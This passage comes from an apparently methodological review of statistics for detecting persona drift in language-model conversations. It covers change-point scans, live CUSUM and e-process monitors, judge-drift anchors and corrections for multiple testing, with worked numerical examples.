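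Adaptive timing made little difference to the slopes overall (0.11 points per checkpoint, with an interval from −0.08 to 0.29). The full persona text worked somewhat better than the short reminder, by 0.28 points per checkpoint (p = .008). But a straight line fits the scheduled conditions poorly. With the full persona text, scores rose by 0.82 points on average in intervals that contained a prompt and fell by 5.19 in the others, which include the steep early decline. The last checkpoint came directly after a prompt, so a study that ended one checkpoint earlier would probably have found a smaller benefit. The means at each checkpoint show this pattern, with adaptive timing doing better at checkpoints 4 and 6, which did not follow a scheduled prompt. A curve that fits the control data well can therefore be wrong for the other conditions.

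To set the threshold for intervening in the adaptive conditions, the researchers calculated the standard deviation of checkpoint-1 scores across 25 control conversations for each model and symptom level, then averaged the four models' values. The threshold was 4.31 points for strong symptoms and 4.36 for moderate ones. It takes account of ordinary variation between runs, but it is low. If scores at two checkpoints varied independently by this amount, their difference would exceed the threshold about 48 percent of the time without any drift. Reducing that rate to 5 percent would require a threshold of about 12 points. The true rate is probably lower than 48 percent, because lasting differences between conversations cancel when one checkpoint's score is subtracted from the other's. Still, the adaptive conditions intervened in a median of three to five of the five possible places, so they had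 little chance to be more selective than a fixed schedule.

Several models produced convergence or singularity warnings. For the singular fits, the researchers removed the correlation between the random intercept and slope, and for most of the analyses with warnings they also tried six different fitting algorithms. The slopes after the bend at checkpoint 2 stayed the same. These checks show that the estimates are numerically stable, but not that the random effects are adequate. The models give each conversation a single random slope across all seven checkpoints, even though the average curve bends. Computing one slope per conversation from checkpoints 2 to 7 and comparing those slopes would test the main result without assuming that a conversation's random slope is the same before and after the bend.

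A fall of 20 points, averaged over 200 conversations, is far too large to be noise. It is less certain that the persona itself faded, because by turn 28 the student may already have described most of the day's difficulties. The control condition cannot show which happened, because the decline occurred in that condition. To find out, the researchers could ask a copy of the persona with no conversation history the friend's late questions and have the judges rate its replies.

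Leins and colleagues note that their result need not contradict *Drift No More?*, because they measured change from the start of each conversation rather than distance from another model. The customers' tasks may also have kept reminding the models of their goals. In any case, a score that cannot fall below zero must eventually level off, and an average of 7.6 is already close to that limit.

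## Finding when a change began and monitoring for it live

Leins and colleagues could decide in advance where their curve would bend, because they knew when the first scheduled prompts could take effect. Most researchers don't know when a change began and have to search for the change point, the time at which the distribution of a series of measurements shifts. If the conversations are finished, they can use both early and late checkpoints to locate it. An operator who wants a warning during a conversation has only the turns so far and must decide after each one whether to raise an alarm.

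### Scanning finished conversations

Suppose that in the invented study, the average scores at turns 0, 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 are 3.60, 3.58, 3.62, 3.37, 3.33 and 3.35. A scan tries each gap between neighbouring checkpoints as a candidate split and compares the scores on either side. Grantham, Clarke and Shi (2026), in *Changepoint Detection As Model Selection*, write out the most common statistic for this, the cumulative sum or CUSUM:

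C(k) = [y(1) + … + y(k)] − (k/n) × [y(1) + … + y(n)]

Here y(1) to y(n) are the scores at the n checkpoints, and k is the number of checkpoints before the split. The value equals k(n − k)/n times the difference between the average scores before and after the split, so a split with only one checkpoint on one side gets less weight.

| Split between turns | Average before | Average after | C(k) |
|---|---|---|---|
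| 0 and 10 | 3.60 | 3.45 | 0.125 |
| 10 and 20 | 3.59 | 3.42 | 0.230 |
| 20 and 30 | 3.60 | 3.35 | 0.375 |
| 30 and 40 | 3.54 | 3.34 | 0.270 |
| 40 and 50 | 3.50 | 3.35 | 0.125 |

The largest value suggests a change between turns 20 and 30, but even a series of pure noise has a largest value. Because the team picked this split for looking the most extreme, it has to compare the maximum with the maxima of drift-free series.

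The test scales C(k) by dividing it by σ√n, where σ is the standard deviation of one score. In a long, drift-free series of independent measurements, the scaled value at a middle split chosen in advance exceeds 0.98 in either direction 5 percent of the time. *Good Practices and Common Pitfalls in Climate Time Series Changepoint Techniques* (Lund, Beaulieu and colleagues, 2023) gives 1.358 as the 5 percent threshold for the maximum over all splits. A team that searched all the splits but kept the threshold of 0.98 would report a change in about 29 percent of drift-free series. Lund and colleagues put this mistake first on their list of pitfalls and name several climate papers that made it. They also recommend summing the squares of all the scaled values instead of taking the largest, because the sum detects a single shift more often. The location of the largest value still gives the date of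 the change.

A scan cannot detect a change that leaves the score's distribution the same. Song (2026), in *Nonparametric Change-Point Detection for Modern Data*, proves this for any measure that treats each observation separately. Because opposite movements cancel in the average of all 20 probes, the team may have to scan the probes or traits separately. The null distribution would then have to account for searching over probes or traits as well as turns.

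### Why shuffling the turns fails

The threshold of 1.358 is an approximation for long series, and six checkpoints are far too few for it. The obvious alternative seems to be a permutation test, which shuffles the checkpoints, repeats the full scan on each shuffled series and counts how many of the resulting maxima equal or exceed the original.

With so few checkpoints, the test has almost no power. Of the 720 possible orders of the six averages, 72 put the three high scores either first or last, and all of these give a maximum of 0.375. The p-value is therefore 0.10, and it would still be 0.10 if the drop were two points instead of 0.25.

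Neighbouring turns in a conversation usually resemble each other, so even without drift the score stays above its average for a while and then below it. A scan can easily flag such a stretch as a break, and adding checkpoints does not prevent this. Shuffling the scores breaks up these stretches, so the scan's maximum tends to be lower in shuffled series than in real drift-free conversations, and an ordinary observed maximum can look exceptional.

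The Central England Temperature record gives a real example. Lund and colleagues scanned the 121 yearly values from 1900 to 2020 and found the largest shift in 1988. Treating the values as independent gives a p-value below one in a million, but neighbouring years had a correlation of 0.425. After the researchers removed the part of each value that the previous year predicted, the p-value rose to .31. When they also allowed for a steady warming trend, the 1988 shift became significant again, at about .04.

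One remedy is to shuffle blocks of neighbouring measurements instead of single ones, as *Change-point detection for multivariate and non-Euclidean data with local dependency* (2019) proposes. This keeps the correlation within each block, but short blocks still lose much of the correlation between neighbours, and long blocks can be arranged in only a few ways. A conversation with six or twelve checkpoints is too short for any block length to avoid both problems.

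### Control conversations as the null

Unlike climatologists, drift researchers can generate more histories. If a team has 12 control conversations on a neutral topic, it can shuffle whole conversations between the groups while keeping the turns within each conversation in order.

1. At each checkpoint, subtract the average control score from the average score of the studied conversations.
2. Scan the six differences and record the largest absolute value of C(k).
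3. Deal the 24 conversations at random into two groups of 12 and repeat the first two steps.
4. Do this 9,999 times and calculate the p-value from the maxima, as in any permutation test.

Shuffling leaves the correlated stretches within each conversation intact, so the shuffled maxima reflect them too. There are about 2.7 million ways to form the groups, enough to allow small p-values.

Subtracting the controls also removes any decline that happens in all conversations of this length. Climatologists do something similar when they subtract the record of a nearby weather station. Lund and colleagues warn that a break in the reference series will also appear in the difference. The team should therefore plot both groups before interpreting an estimate of when a change began.

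For a single conversation, the team can compare its maximum with the maximum from each control. With 12 controls, the smallest possible p-value is 1/13, or .077, so the team needs at least 19 controls to reach .05. The controls also need the same length and checkpoints as the conversation, because a longer series has more chances to produce a large value.

### An interval for the onset

The estimated onset of a change should be given as a range at least as wide as the gap between checkpoints. If the score drops between checkpoints at turns 20 and 30, the change could have begun at any turn from 21 to 30. The 12 positions in the main ContextEcho session are about 100 user turns apart, so a sudden change there would be hard to trace to a particular exchange.

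Noise further widens the range of turns in which the change could have begun. The usual method is to test each candidate split and keep those the test doesn't reject. If the true change came between turns 20 and 30, the expected scores at turns 0, 10 and 20 should be equal, and so should those at turns 30, 40 and 50. Each conversation contributes one value to each comparison, so correlation between turns doesn't invalidate the test.

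A split between turns 10 and 20 would put turn 20 in the later group, but the average at turn 20 is 0.27 points higher than at the next three checkpoints. With a standard error of about 0.09, that is a difference of three standard errors, so the team can reject this split. A split between turns 30 and 40 would put turn 30 in the earlier group, but the average at turn 30 is 0.23 points lower than at the earlier checkpoints, or about 2.6 standard errors, so the team can reject that split too. Only the split between turns 20 and 30 remains, so the 95 percent confidence set for the onset is turns 21 to 30. With half as many conversations, the set would probably include the neighbouring gaps.

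This method needs no correction for the number of splits. As Song explains, the set misses the true onset only if the test at the true split rejects it, which happens at most 5 percent of the time. But each test must be valid. *ARC* (2026), which presents a method for locating change points, reports a simulation with a correlation of 0.5 between neighbours and a shift of two standard deviations. With ordinary shuffling, intervals meant to contain the true time in 90 percent of cases did so in only 24 to 30 percent for the most precise scores. Shuffling blocks of ten raised this to about 85 percent, but the intervals widened from two or three time points to roughly 15.

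A team that has saved its transcripts can narrow the range afterwards by probing copies of the conversations at turns 22, 24, 26 and 28. It should also draw new answers at turns 20 and 30, because the old ones were used in choosing this interval and so probably exaggerate the drop.

All of this assumes that the conversations changed at the same turn. If each persona breaks abruptly but at a different time, the average score declines smoothly and there is no common onset. In the invented study, each conversation has 100 answers per checkpoint, so the difference between two of its checkpoints has a sampling standard error of 0.07. A sudden drop of 0.25 points should be visible in the individual curves.

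### When a slope looks like a break

Now suppose the score had fallen evenly, from 3.60 to 3.55, 3.50, 3.45, 3.40 and 3.35. The values of C(k) are then 0.125, 0.200, 0.225, 0.200 and 0.125. The maximum is again between turns 20 and 30, although the score fell no faster there. The scan tests whether the average is constant, and when the average changes steadily, the largest difference lies near the middle of the record, as Lund and colleagues point out. A method that looks for several change points may fit the same slope as a series of steps. Shi, Beaulieu and colleagues (2021), in *Changepoint Detection*, describe this as a common misreading of long climate trends.

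The team should therefore fit both a straight line and a step and compare them, for example by BIC. The piecewise curves in the previous section are a compromise between the two. In the invented data, a step fits better than a line, but the two curves never differ by much more than 0.1 points at any checkpoint. That is about one standard error, so 12 conversations are too few to tell whether the change was sudden or gradual.

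Many persona measurements are more likely to change gradually than in a single step. When Lu and colleagues tracked one direction in their models' internal activity, its value often fell gradually over conversations about therapy or philosophy, or was low from the start. In some writing conversations, it started low and moved back towards the Assistant. A single onset point would describe none of these patterns well.

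### Repeated checks and false alarms

*Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* (Xie, 2026) treats a deployed model as a process in which each reply depends on the history so far. A monitor scores each completed interaction and combines the scores into a running statistic W(t). It raises an alarm at the first turn where W(t) exceeds a threshold b. To set b, the operator runs the monitor under reference conditions, where nothing has changed, and chooses a value that gives an acceptable rate of false alarms. A lower threshold catches real changes sooner but raises more false alarms.

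Many operators repeat an ordinary test after each new score and stop when p falls below .05. The 5 percent false-alarm rate applies to a single test at a time fixed in advance. If the checks were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 1 − 0.95ᵐ after m checks, which is 64 percent for 20 checks and 92 percent for 50. Successive checks share most of their data, so the chance grows more slowly, but it keeps growing as long as the monitor runs.

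A monitor can be accurate on single turns and still raise false alarms over a long session. *Nautilus Compass* (2026) is a live persona-drift monitor for coding agents. It compares each user prompt with a few texts that describe wanted and unwanted behaviour, and labels the turn as aligned, neutral or a deviation. Its main result is an AUC of 0.92, which means that a case with drift scores higher than a case without it 92 percent of the time. But sessions can last for hundreds of turns. If each drift-free turn had an independent 1 percent chance of crossing the alarm threshold, a drift-free session of 500 turns would almost certainly contain a false alarm. The monitor also scores the user's words, so it may flag a situation where drift is likely before the model's answers change, or even if they never do.

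### CUSUM as a live monitor

The live version of CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954 for industrial inspection, adds up evidence from successive scores and discards it when the scores return to normal. Let z(t) be the number of reference standard deviations by which the score at check t lies below its usual average. Then

S(t) = max(0, S(t − 1) + z(t) − κ)

starting from S(0) = 0, with an alarm when S(t) exceeds a threshold h. The allowance κ is usually half the shift that the operator wants to detect. It pulls the sum back towards zero as long as the scores are normal. The following run uses κ = 0.5 and h = 4, and the scores shift after check 5.

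| Check | z(t) | S(t) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 2 | −0.9 | 0 |
| 3 | 1.1 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| 5 | −0.3 | 0 |
| 6 | 1.6 | 1.1 |
| 7 | 0.9 | 1.5 |
| 8 | 1.4 | 2.4 |
| 9 | 0.9 | 2.8 |
| 10 | 1.8 | 4.1 |

The alarm comes at check 10, five checks after the shift began, although no score is 1.96 or more standard deviations below average. The last zero, at check 5, gives an estimate of when the shift began.

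An operator can set the alarm threshold h by running the monitor on complete control conversations and choosing the lowest value at which no more than 5 percent of them trigger an alarm. This calibration applies only to conversations of the same length as the controls. A CUSUM with a fixed threshold will eventually raise a false alarm if it keeps running, so engineers often describe it by its average run length, the mean time until a false alarm.

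Saha and Ramdas (2025), in *Post-detection inference for sequential changepoint localization*, use the data up to an alarm to construct a confidence set for the onset of a change. Their method works with any detector. They also prove that if a detector always raises an alarm eventually, no set of past times can contain the true onset with a guaranteed probability, because the alarm may have come before any change. Their 95 percent guarantee therefore applies only to alarms that follow a real change.

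Improving the score may help more than improving the detector. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) measured how many tokens a model produces between the start of a fabrication and the alarm. At the same false-alarm rate, the delay was 31 tokens with a simple per-token score, 18 with a better score, and 11 to 13 with a learned CUSUM. Accumulating evidence over time accounted for only about a quarter of the improvement.

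### Betting against the absence of drift

An e-process gives a guarantee that holds no matter how often the operator looks. Imagine a gambler who starts with a wealth of 1 and bets that the score will fall below its reference average. Rescale each score y(t) to lie between 0 and 1, and let q be the reference average. At every check, the gambler's wealth is multiplied by

e(t) = 1 + λ(t) × (q − y(t))

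so that after t checks it is W(t) = e(1) × e(2) × … × e(t). The stake λ(t) may depend on earlier scores but not on y(t), and it must be small enough that the wealth can't become negative. If there is no drift, the expected value of q − y(t) is zero and the game is fair. A theorem by the mathematician Jean Ville then limits the gambler's luck: the probability that the wealth ever reaches 1/α is at most α. An alarm at a wealth of 20 therefore has a false-alarm probability of at most 5 percent over the whole run, even if the operator checks after every turn and stops whenever it seems convenient. Statisticians call such a procedure anytime-valid.

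In the invented study, the usual rating of 3.60 becomes a q of 0.65, and a drop of 0.25 points becomes a drop of 0.0625. With a constant stake of 2, the wealth grows by about 12.5 percent per check and passes 20 after 26 checks. A CUSUM designed using the known size of the sampling noise would detect the drop much faster. The e-process is slower because it assumes only that the ratings are bounded and that their usual average is correct.

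A valid bet can also miss a change or detect it late. *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (2026) gives the extreme example of a gambler who never stakes anything and so never raises an alarm, true or false. In an example from *Bayes, E-values and Testing* (2026), the bet was tuned to a rate of 80 percent, but the true rate was 55 percent and evidence did not build up. The monitor in *When Your Model Stops Working* (2026) sets its bets using all past data, so the longer it runs before a change, the more observations it needs to detect it.

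For persona drift, the least secure assumption is that the expected score is q at every check, whatever came before. Ordinary conversations may not satisfy this. If their average change is zero but the changes have a standard deviation of 0.3 points, as in the invented study, about one conversation in five will settle at least 0.25 points below the reference. An e-process will raise an alarm in most of these if it runs long enough. The alarms are correct in that the average is lower, but these conversations are within the ordinary range of variation. An operator can allow for this by testing whether the average has fallen by more than a stated margin. The operator can instead take one score from each new conversation, which detects a change in the model or its users but not when drift begins within a conversation.

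### *Who Drifted* and the changing judge

A live monitor usually relies on a judge model to score the replies. The provider may update the judge without notice, which can lower the scores even though the monitored system hasn't changed. To tell a change in the judge from a change in the system, *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) uses 200 fixed items, called anchors, that people have already rated. After every fifth item of the live stream, the current judge rates one anchor drawn at random, and an e-process tracks the gap between its rating and the human one. Because the anchor texts and human ratings never change, a shift in this gap means that the judge has changed, whether or not the monitored system has.

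A separate e-process monitors the live scores. If only this process raises an alarm, the verdict is that the system changed. If the anchors raise an alarm first, or within a set number of items after the live-score alarm, the verdict is that the judge changed. The waiting period matters because a harsher judge also lowers the live scores, which may set off the live-score alarm before the anchors provide enough evidence.

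Li tested this on ratings of chat replies and of summaries, using 60 simulated streams of 1,200 items for each condition. The comparison methods received the same anchor ratings. One, which Li describes as standard industry practice, repeated a z-test on a rolling window after each new rating, at the 5 percent level. Another was Page–Hinkley, a close relative of CUSUM, with a threshold calibrated on 60 separate drift-free streams. The detection rates below are for streams in which the provider's newer and slightly more lenient model replaced the judge at item 300.

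| Method | False alarms, chat replies | False alarms, summaries | Detected, chat replies | Detected, summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rolling z-test | 75% | 67% | 73% | 83% |
| Page–Hinkley | 8% | 3% | 8% | 40% |
| E-process | 3% | 3% | 97% | 83% |

The z-test raised an alarm in most streams in which nothing changed, so its alarms are almost no evidence of a change. In 16 of the 60 chat streams with a change, its first alarm came before the change. When it did work, it was faster than the e-process, with a median delay on summaries of 168 items compared with 555. Two false alarms in 60 streams are compatible with a true rate of up to about 11 percent, but the e-process's rate provably can't exceed the chosen 10 percent.

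To test the method's verdicts, Li told the original judge to mark more strictly, which also lowered the live scores. With a waiting period of 300 items, the method correctly attributed the drop to the judge in 110 of 120 streams of chat replies and in all 120 streams of summaries. The method can give the wrong verdict when there are too few anchors. With 50 anchors and one rating per 20 items, an artificial change in the judge led to the wrong verdict in 48 of 60 chat streams, because the main alarm came long before the anchor ratings could correct it.

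A drift study can use the same design, with saved answers to persona probes as the anchors. The judge would rate some of them again with every batch. Its original ratings would be enough of a reference to detect a change in the judge, but human ratings also show whether the new judge is closer to people's opinions or further away. The anchors should include replies from late in long conversations, because a judge that became stricter only about late replies would produce the same pattern as persona drift, and Li's anchors have little power to detect a judge that changes on only one kind of text. If people's standards change, the anchors need new human ratings.

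### *The Silent Cost*: no clean reference period

A monitor that uses the start of a conversation as its reference needs that start to be stable. Şenol (2026), in *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*, found no stable start when measuring accuracy rather than persona. In dialogues of 100 turns, three models had to track budgets, stock, laboratory containers or project dates, and every turn had one correct answer. Accuracy fell from about 60 percent in the first five turns to about 10 percent after turn 20. When the models received a correct summary of the current state instead of the history, accuracy after turn 20 stayed between 65 and 71 percent.

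The decline began in the first turns, before a detector could establish a baseline. It also appeared in the constant-difficulty dialogues meant to supply the null distribution, so most detector settings for accuracy had no threshold that kept false alarms below 5 percent. The main monitor averaged over 20 turns and then ignored its first 20 averages, so it could not raise an alarm before turn 40, although the first scheduled change in difficulty came at turn 34.

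Persona researchers can run into the same problem, since the gap in ContextEcho was already there at the first checkpoint. They can avoid it by using fresh sessions as the reference. Control conversations of the same length may contain the same early decline, so a threshold set on them would count that decline as normal. Comparing against these controls can show only whether the studied conversations changed more than the controls did.

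Consistent answers don't rule out drift. As GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell from 61 to 8 percent, the similarity between its repeated answers to the same turn rose from 0.94 to 0.98, so it was making its errors consistently. A persona monitor that checks only for growing variability would likewise miss a model that has consistently adopted a new persona.

### How small a drop one conversation can reveal

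Şenol also derives the smallest drop in accuracy that a monitor of this kind can detect. The monitor averages accuracy over a window of W turns in m dialogues, or mW answers in total. Suppose the answers are independent and the chance of a correct answer falls from p₀ to p₁ = p₀ − δ. The standard deviation of a single answer is σ₀ = √(p₀(1 − p₀)) before the drop and σ₁ = √(p₁(1 − p₁)) after it.

1. Without a drop, the window average has a mean of p₀ and a standard deviation of σ₀/√(mW). For a false-alarm rate of 5 percent, the threshold must be 1.645 of these standard deviations below p₀.
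2. After the drop, the average has a mean of p₀ − δ and a standard deviation of σ₁/√(mW). To fall below the threshold 80 percent of the time, its mean must be at least 0.84 of these standard deviations below the threshold.
3. The drop has to cover both distances:

δ ≥ (1.645σ₀ + 0.84σ₁) / √(mW)

With p₀ = 0.8, σ₀ is 0.4. For one dialogue and a window of 20 turns, δ = 0.24 gives p₁ = 0.56 and σ₁ = 0.50. The right-hand side is then (0.66 + 0.42)/4.47 = 0.24, which equals δ. The smallest detectable drop is therefore 0.24, from 80 to 56 percent. Pooling six dialogues lowers it to 0.10, and pooling 18 lowers it to 0.05.

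These figures assume that the monitor tests only once. If it tests after each of the 67 turns from 34 to 100 and divides the 5 percent false-alarm rate among those tests, the detectable drops grow to 0.38, 0.15 and 0.09. Correlation between turns raises them further. In simulations, the actual detectors reached 80 percent detection from one dialogue only for drops of about 0.5, whereas the changes in difficulty that Şenol wanted to detect lowered accuracy by 0.1 to 0.3. A monitor that pools many conversations can detect changes of that size, but it can't identify which conversation to interrupt.

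Pooling leaves fewer streams for checking the false-alarm rate. If the true rate is f, the probability of no alarms in n independent drift-free streams is (1 − f)ⁿ. The largest rate that still gives this result at least 5 percent of the time is

f = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If a monitor raises no alarms on 12 drift-free streams, the 95 percent upper confidence limit on its false-alarm rate is 22 percent, because a monitor with that rate would raise no alarms on 12 such streams about one time in 20. With two streams, the limit is 78 percent. Confirming a rate of at most 5 percent would take 59 drift-free conversations without an alarm, so the 12 control conversations in the invented study are too few.

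## Testing many probes without collecting false positives

A study that tests many scores once collects false positives, just as a monitor does when it checks one score many times. In the invented study, 20 probes at five later checkpoints give 100 tests of change since turn 0. If nothing has drifted, each test still has a 5 percent chance of a p-value below .05, so the team should expect about five false positives. If the tests are also independent, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4 percent. With three personas, two models and two scoring rules, the study would have 1,200 tests and about 60 expected false positives.

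Correlation between the tests changes how false positives are distributed across studies, but not their expected number. Probes in the same conversations tend to move together, so many drift-free studies will have no false positives and a few will have a dozen or more. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) gives an example with six pairwise comparisons among four models. The chance of at least one false positive would be 26 percent if the tests were independent, but it was about 19 percent in the paper's simulation.

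A count of significant results is hard to interpret without the number of tests. *Surface Fairness, Deep Bias* (2025) ran 720 tests to compare four models' exam answers under different personas in 18 subjects. Five differences were significant, while chance alone could have produced as many as 36. The count was probably so low because the personas' answers rarely differed. In its exact form, the test used cannot reach p < .05 unless two personas differ in correctness on at least six questions. Two differences remained significant after correction for multiple testing.

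### Choosing the family of tests

A multiple-testing correction applies to a family, the set of tests over which a team wants to limit false positives. The team's claim determines which tests belong to the family. If the team will report persona drift whenever any of 100 tests is significant, all 100 belong to one family.

*Incoherent Values?* (2026), a study of models' preferences, treats all the tests within one model as a family. This grouping suits separate claims about each model. But if ten unchanged models each have a 5 percent chance of a false positive, the chance that at least one appears to drift is about 40 percent. A claim that some models drift therefore needs a family that includes the tests from all the models.

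The correction should also include tests that the team ran but did not publish. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, ranks nine models and highlights the eight gaps between neighbours, but it corrects for all 36 possible pairs. Three of the eight gaps are not significant after this correction. A team that runs 20 drift probes and reports only the four most interesting should likewise correct for all 20.

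The family of tests has to be fixed before anyone sees the data, because afterwards it is easy to justify leaving out tests with uninteresting results. Lin recommends including the family in the preregistration, a dated public plan, since every extra prompt variant, model setting or robustness check adds comparisons. Ding and colleagues fixed the positions, models and analysis plan of their main experiment in this way and published a digital fingerprint of each planning document. They acknowledge that a fingerprint can show that a document hasn't changed, but not that it predates the data.

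The results should also state how many tests each family contains. *More Than Just Style* (2026), a benchmark of how personality affects models, reports these counts with both raw and corrected p-values, so readers who would group the tests differently can redo the correction.

### Three corrections on one list of p-values

Suppose the team's 20 probes measure five traits, four per trait, and the team tests each trait for a change between turn 0 and turn 50. The table lists the p-values from smallest to largest, with the limit each has to meet under three common corrections.

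| Trait | p-value | Bonferroni limit | Holm limit | Benjamini–Hochberg limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness | .004 | .0100 | .0100 | .0100 |
| Openness | .011 | .0100 | .0125 | .0200 |
| Extraversion | .015 | .0100 | .0167 | .0300 |
| Conscientiousness | .034 | .0100 | .0250 | .0400 |
| Neuroticism | .320 | .0100 | .0500 | .0500 |

The Bonferroni correction divides .05 by the number of tests, so every p-value has to be at most .01. Only agreeableness passes.

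Holm's method compares the smallest p-value with .05 divided by five, the next smallest with .05 divided by four, and so on, stopping at the first test that fails. Agreeableness, openness and extraversion pass, but conscientiousness fails.

The Benjamini–Hochberg method ranks the m p-values from smallest to largest and gives the one at rank i a limit of (i/m) × .05. It then finds the largest p-value that is within its limit and counts that one and all smaller ones as significant. Here that p-value is .034, for conscientiousness, so four traits pass.

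Bonferroni and Holm both control the familywise error rate, the probability of at least one false positive among all the tests. Bonferroni works because this probability can't exceed the sum of the tests' separate false positive probabilities, which is 5 × .01 = .05 for five tests at the .01 level. This bound holds for any dependence between the tests, although Gelman, Hill and Yajima (2009) write in *Why we (usually) don't have to worry about multiple comparisons* that the correction implicitly assumes independence.

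Holm's method protects against false positives as well as Bonferroni does. If k of the traits have not changed, the method can make its first error only if one of those k has a p-value of at most .05/k, and the chance of that is at most 5 percent. Holm flags every trait that Bonferroni flags and sometimes more, so there is little reason to use Bonferroni except for quick arithmetic.

Benjamini–Hochberg controls the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false positives among the significant results. This is weaker than controlling the chance of any false positive. The rate is an average over many studies, so all four significant traits in one study could be false. The method suits a search for probes worth following up, but not a claim that would fail if a single result were wrong. If every p-value in the family is below .05, the method counts them all as significant, as it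 did for the ten categories of user details that Fang and colleagues tested.

Dependence between tests matters more for Benjamini–Hochberg, because its guarantee holds for independent tests and some kinds of positive correlation, and two-sided tests of correlated probes do not always meet these conditions. A stricter version by Benjamini and Yekutieli holds for any dependence. For m tests, it divides each limit by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m, which is 2.28 for five tests. Only agreeableness passes under these stricter limits.

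### The *Memory Canonicalization* pilot

Vadnere and Lonarkar used these corrections in *Memory Canonicalization* (October 2026), which asked whether rewriting stored notes about a user makes different models interpret them more alike. They tested three versions of each note: the raw text, a version with its ambiguities resolved, and one that also described the user's emotions explicitly. They had three models answer questions based on the notes, then scored how well the answers agreed in facts and in emotional tone. Comparing three pairs of versions on two scores makes six tests.

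The full rewriting raised emotional agreement from 0.682 to 0.732 on a scale from 0 to 1 (p = .010). The other five p-values were .103, .294, .463, .664 and .721. The Bonferroni limit is .05/6 = .0083, so .010 is not significant. Holm's method compares the smallest p-value with the same limit, so no result passes there either. Benjamini–Hochberg compares the p-values, ranked from smallest to largest, with limits that rise from .0083 to .05, and each p-value exceeds its limit. All three methods give the smallest p-value a corrected value of .06.

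Vadnere and Lonarkar therefore call the result exploratory, which is right because they completed their plan only after collecting the data. They also ran a rank-based test on every comparison. For the full rewriting it gave p = .006, which would have passed all three corrections if they had used it as the main test. If all 12 p-values count as one family, however, the Bonferroni limit drops to .0042 and neither result passes. If they had instead named this comparison in advance as their one primary test, .010 would have been significant without any correction.

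They also checked the averages at five interim points, after 14 to 108 notes. In several of the early checks, resolving ambiguities seemed to improve factual agreement most. In the full data, that improvement was only 0.009 (p = .463).

### Permuting whole conversations

Bonferroni and Holm allow for the worst possible dependence, so they are too strict when probes move together. If two probes always gave the same change, testing both would add no risk of a false positive, but both corrections would still adjust for two tests. A permutation test based on the largest statistic takes the actual correlations into account. With 12 studied and 12 control conversations, the test works as follows.

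1. For each of the 100 combinations of probe and checkpoint, compute every conversation's change since turn 0. Compare the two groups with a t-value.
2. Deal the 24 conversations at random into two groups of 12, keeping all 100 changes of each conversation together. Recompute the 100 t-values and record only the largest, ignoring its sign.
3. Repeat the second step 9,999 times, and compare each original t-value with the recorded maxima to get its corrected p-value, as in any permutation test.

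A family of tests contains a false positive exactly when its largest statistic exceeds the threshold, as the brain-imaging paper *Connectivity-based fixel enhancement* explains. Controlling the maximum therefore controls the familywise error rate. Shuffling complete brain images, or complete conversations, preserves the correlations among the tests. If all 100 tests were independent, a t-value would have to exceed about 4.1, whereas the single-test threshold of 2.07 would be enough if they were perfectly correlated. The right threshold for real probes lies somewhere in between, and shuffling gives it without requiring an estimate of the correlations.

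The maximum should be taken over t-values rather than raw changes, because the noisiest probes would otherwise produce most of the maxima and hide changes in the steadier ones.

*Permutation‐based multiple testing corrections for P‐values and confidence intervals* (Watson, Akinyemi and Hemming, 2023) adapts this method to medical trials that randomise whole clinics or villages, which correspond to conversations here. It uses Romano and Wolf's stepwise version, which drops the largest statistic once it passes the threshold and takes the maxima over the remaining tests, so the threshold falls as it does in Holm's method. In the paper's simulations with correlated outcomes, this version kept the error rate at its intended level and was more efficient than Bonferroni or Holm.

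The method also helps when there are few conversations. With four in each group, the smallest possible two-sided permutation p-value is .029. Bonferroni would double that to .057 for two tests, so no result could be significant at the .05 level. The corrected p-value from the maximum can still be as low as .029, however many probes there are.

### Partial pooling in a multilevel model

Gelman and colleagues reject the usual aim of these corrections. In social science, they argue, a true effect is almost never exactly zero, so the serious errors are getting its sign wrong or badly misjudging its size. Instead of widening the intervals, they fit a multilevel model, which treats the effects as draws from a common distribution and pulls each estimate towards the average. For a drift study, the pulled estimate for one probe is

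pooled change = w × (the probe's own change) + (1 − w) × (average change)

w = τ² / (τ² + s²)

where s is the standard error of the probe's own change and τ is the standard deviation of the true changes across probes. Suppose the average change is −0.25, s is 0.1 and τ is 0.05. Then w is 0.2, and a probe that seemed to fall by 0.50 has a pooled change of −0.30. The difference between two probes shrinks faster than its uncertainty does, so its z-value (the difference divided by its standard error) is multiplied by √w, or 0.45. A difference of three standard errors becomes one of 1.3.

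To test the approach, Gelman and colleagues simulated a coaching programme in eight schools where the true effects varied little relative to the noise. Ordinary tests found at least one significant difference between schools in 47 percent of 1,000 simulations, and only 63 percent of the significant differences had the correct sign. Pooling reduced the first figure to 5 percent and raised the second to 89 percent.

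Their argument about exact zeros applies well to language models, since 50 turns of text probably change every answer's probabilities at least slightly. But pooling protects against false positives only for effects that the model treats as random. *Generics in science communication* (2026) skips any further correction because its models include random effects for participants and for the conclusions they read. Those random effects do not shrink a comparison between fixed conditions. Likewise, the random effects in the mixed-effects model for drift do not shrink β₃, the average difference in change between studied and control conversations.

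*Should we be concerned about multiple comparisons in hierarchical Bayesian models?* (Ogle, Peltier and colleagues, 2019) tested the approach in 2,016 simulated scenarios, with some group averages set exactly equal. Pooling never raised the familywise error rate above that of separate estimates and often lowered it, but the rate was still above 5 percent in about 73 percent of the scenarios. That share depends on which scenarios the researchers chose. The rate was highest with weak pooling, many groups and unequal amounts of data. A drift study also has unequal amounts of data if the model refuses to answer at some checkpoints.

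Lewis and Thayer (2013), in *Undesirable optimality results in multiple testing?*, raise a theoretical objection. Procedures for multiple comparisons should be more cautious than separate tests, but some that are optimal for multilevel models appear to be no more cautious.

Pooling also assumes that we have no reason in advance to expect some probes to change more than others. Suppose 19 probes have not changed and one has truly fallen by 0.5, with s = 0.1 as before. Pooling will then shrink the estimated fall for that probe to about 0.28. Gelman and colleagues acknowledge that outcomes from very different domains need a more elaborate model. In a drift study, that could mean a separate average for each category of probe. Pooling is most useful for estimating how much each probe changed, while a permutation test is more reliable for judging whether any of them did.

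### What one average can hide

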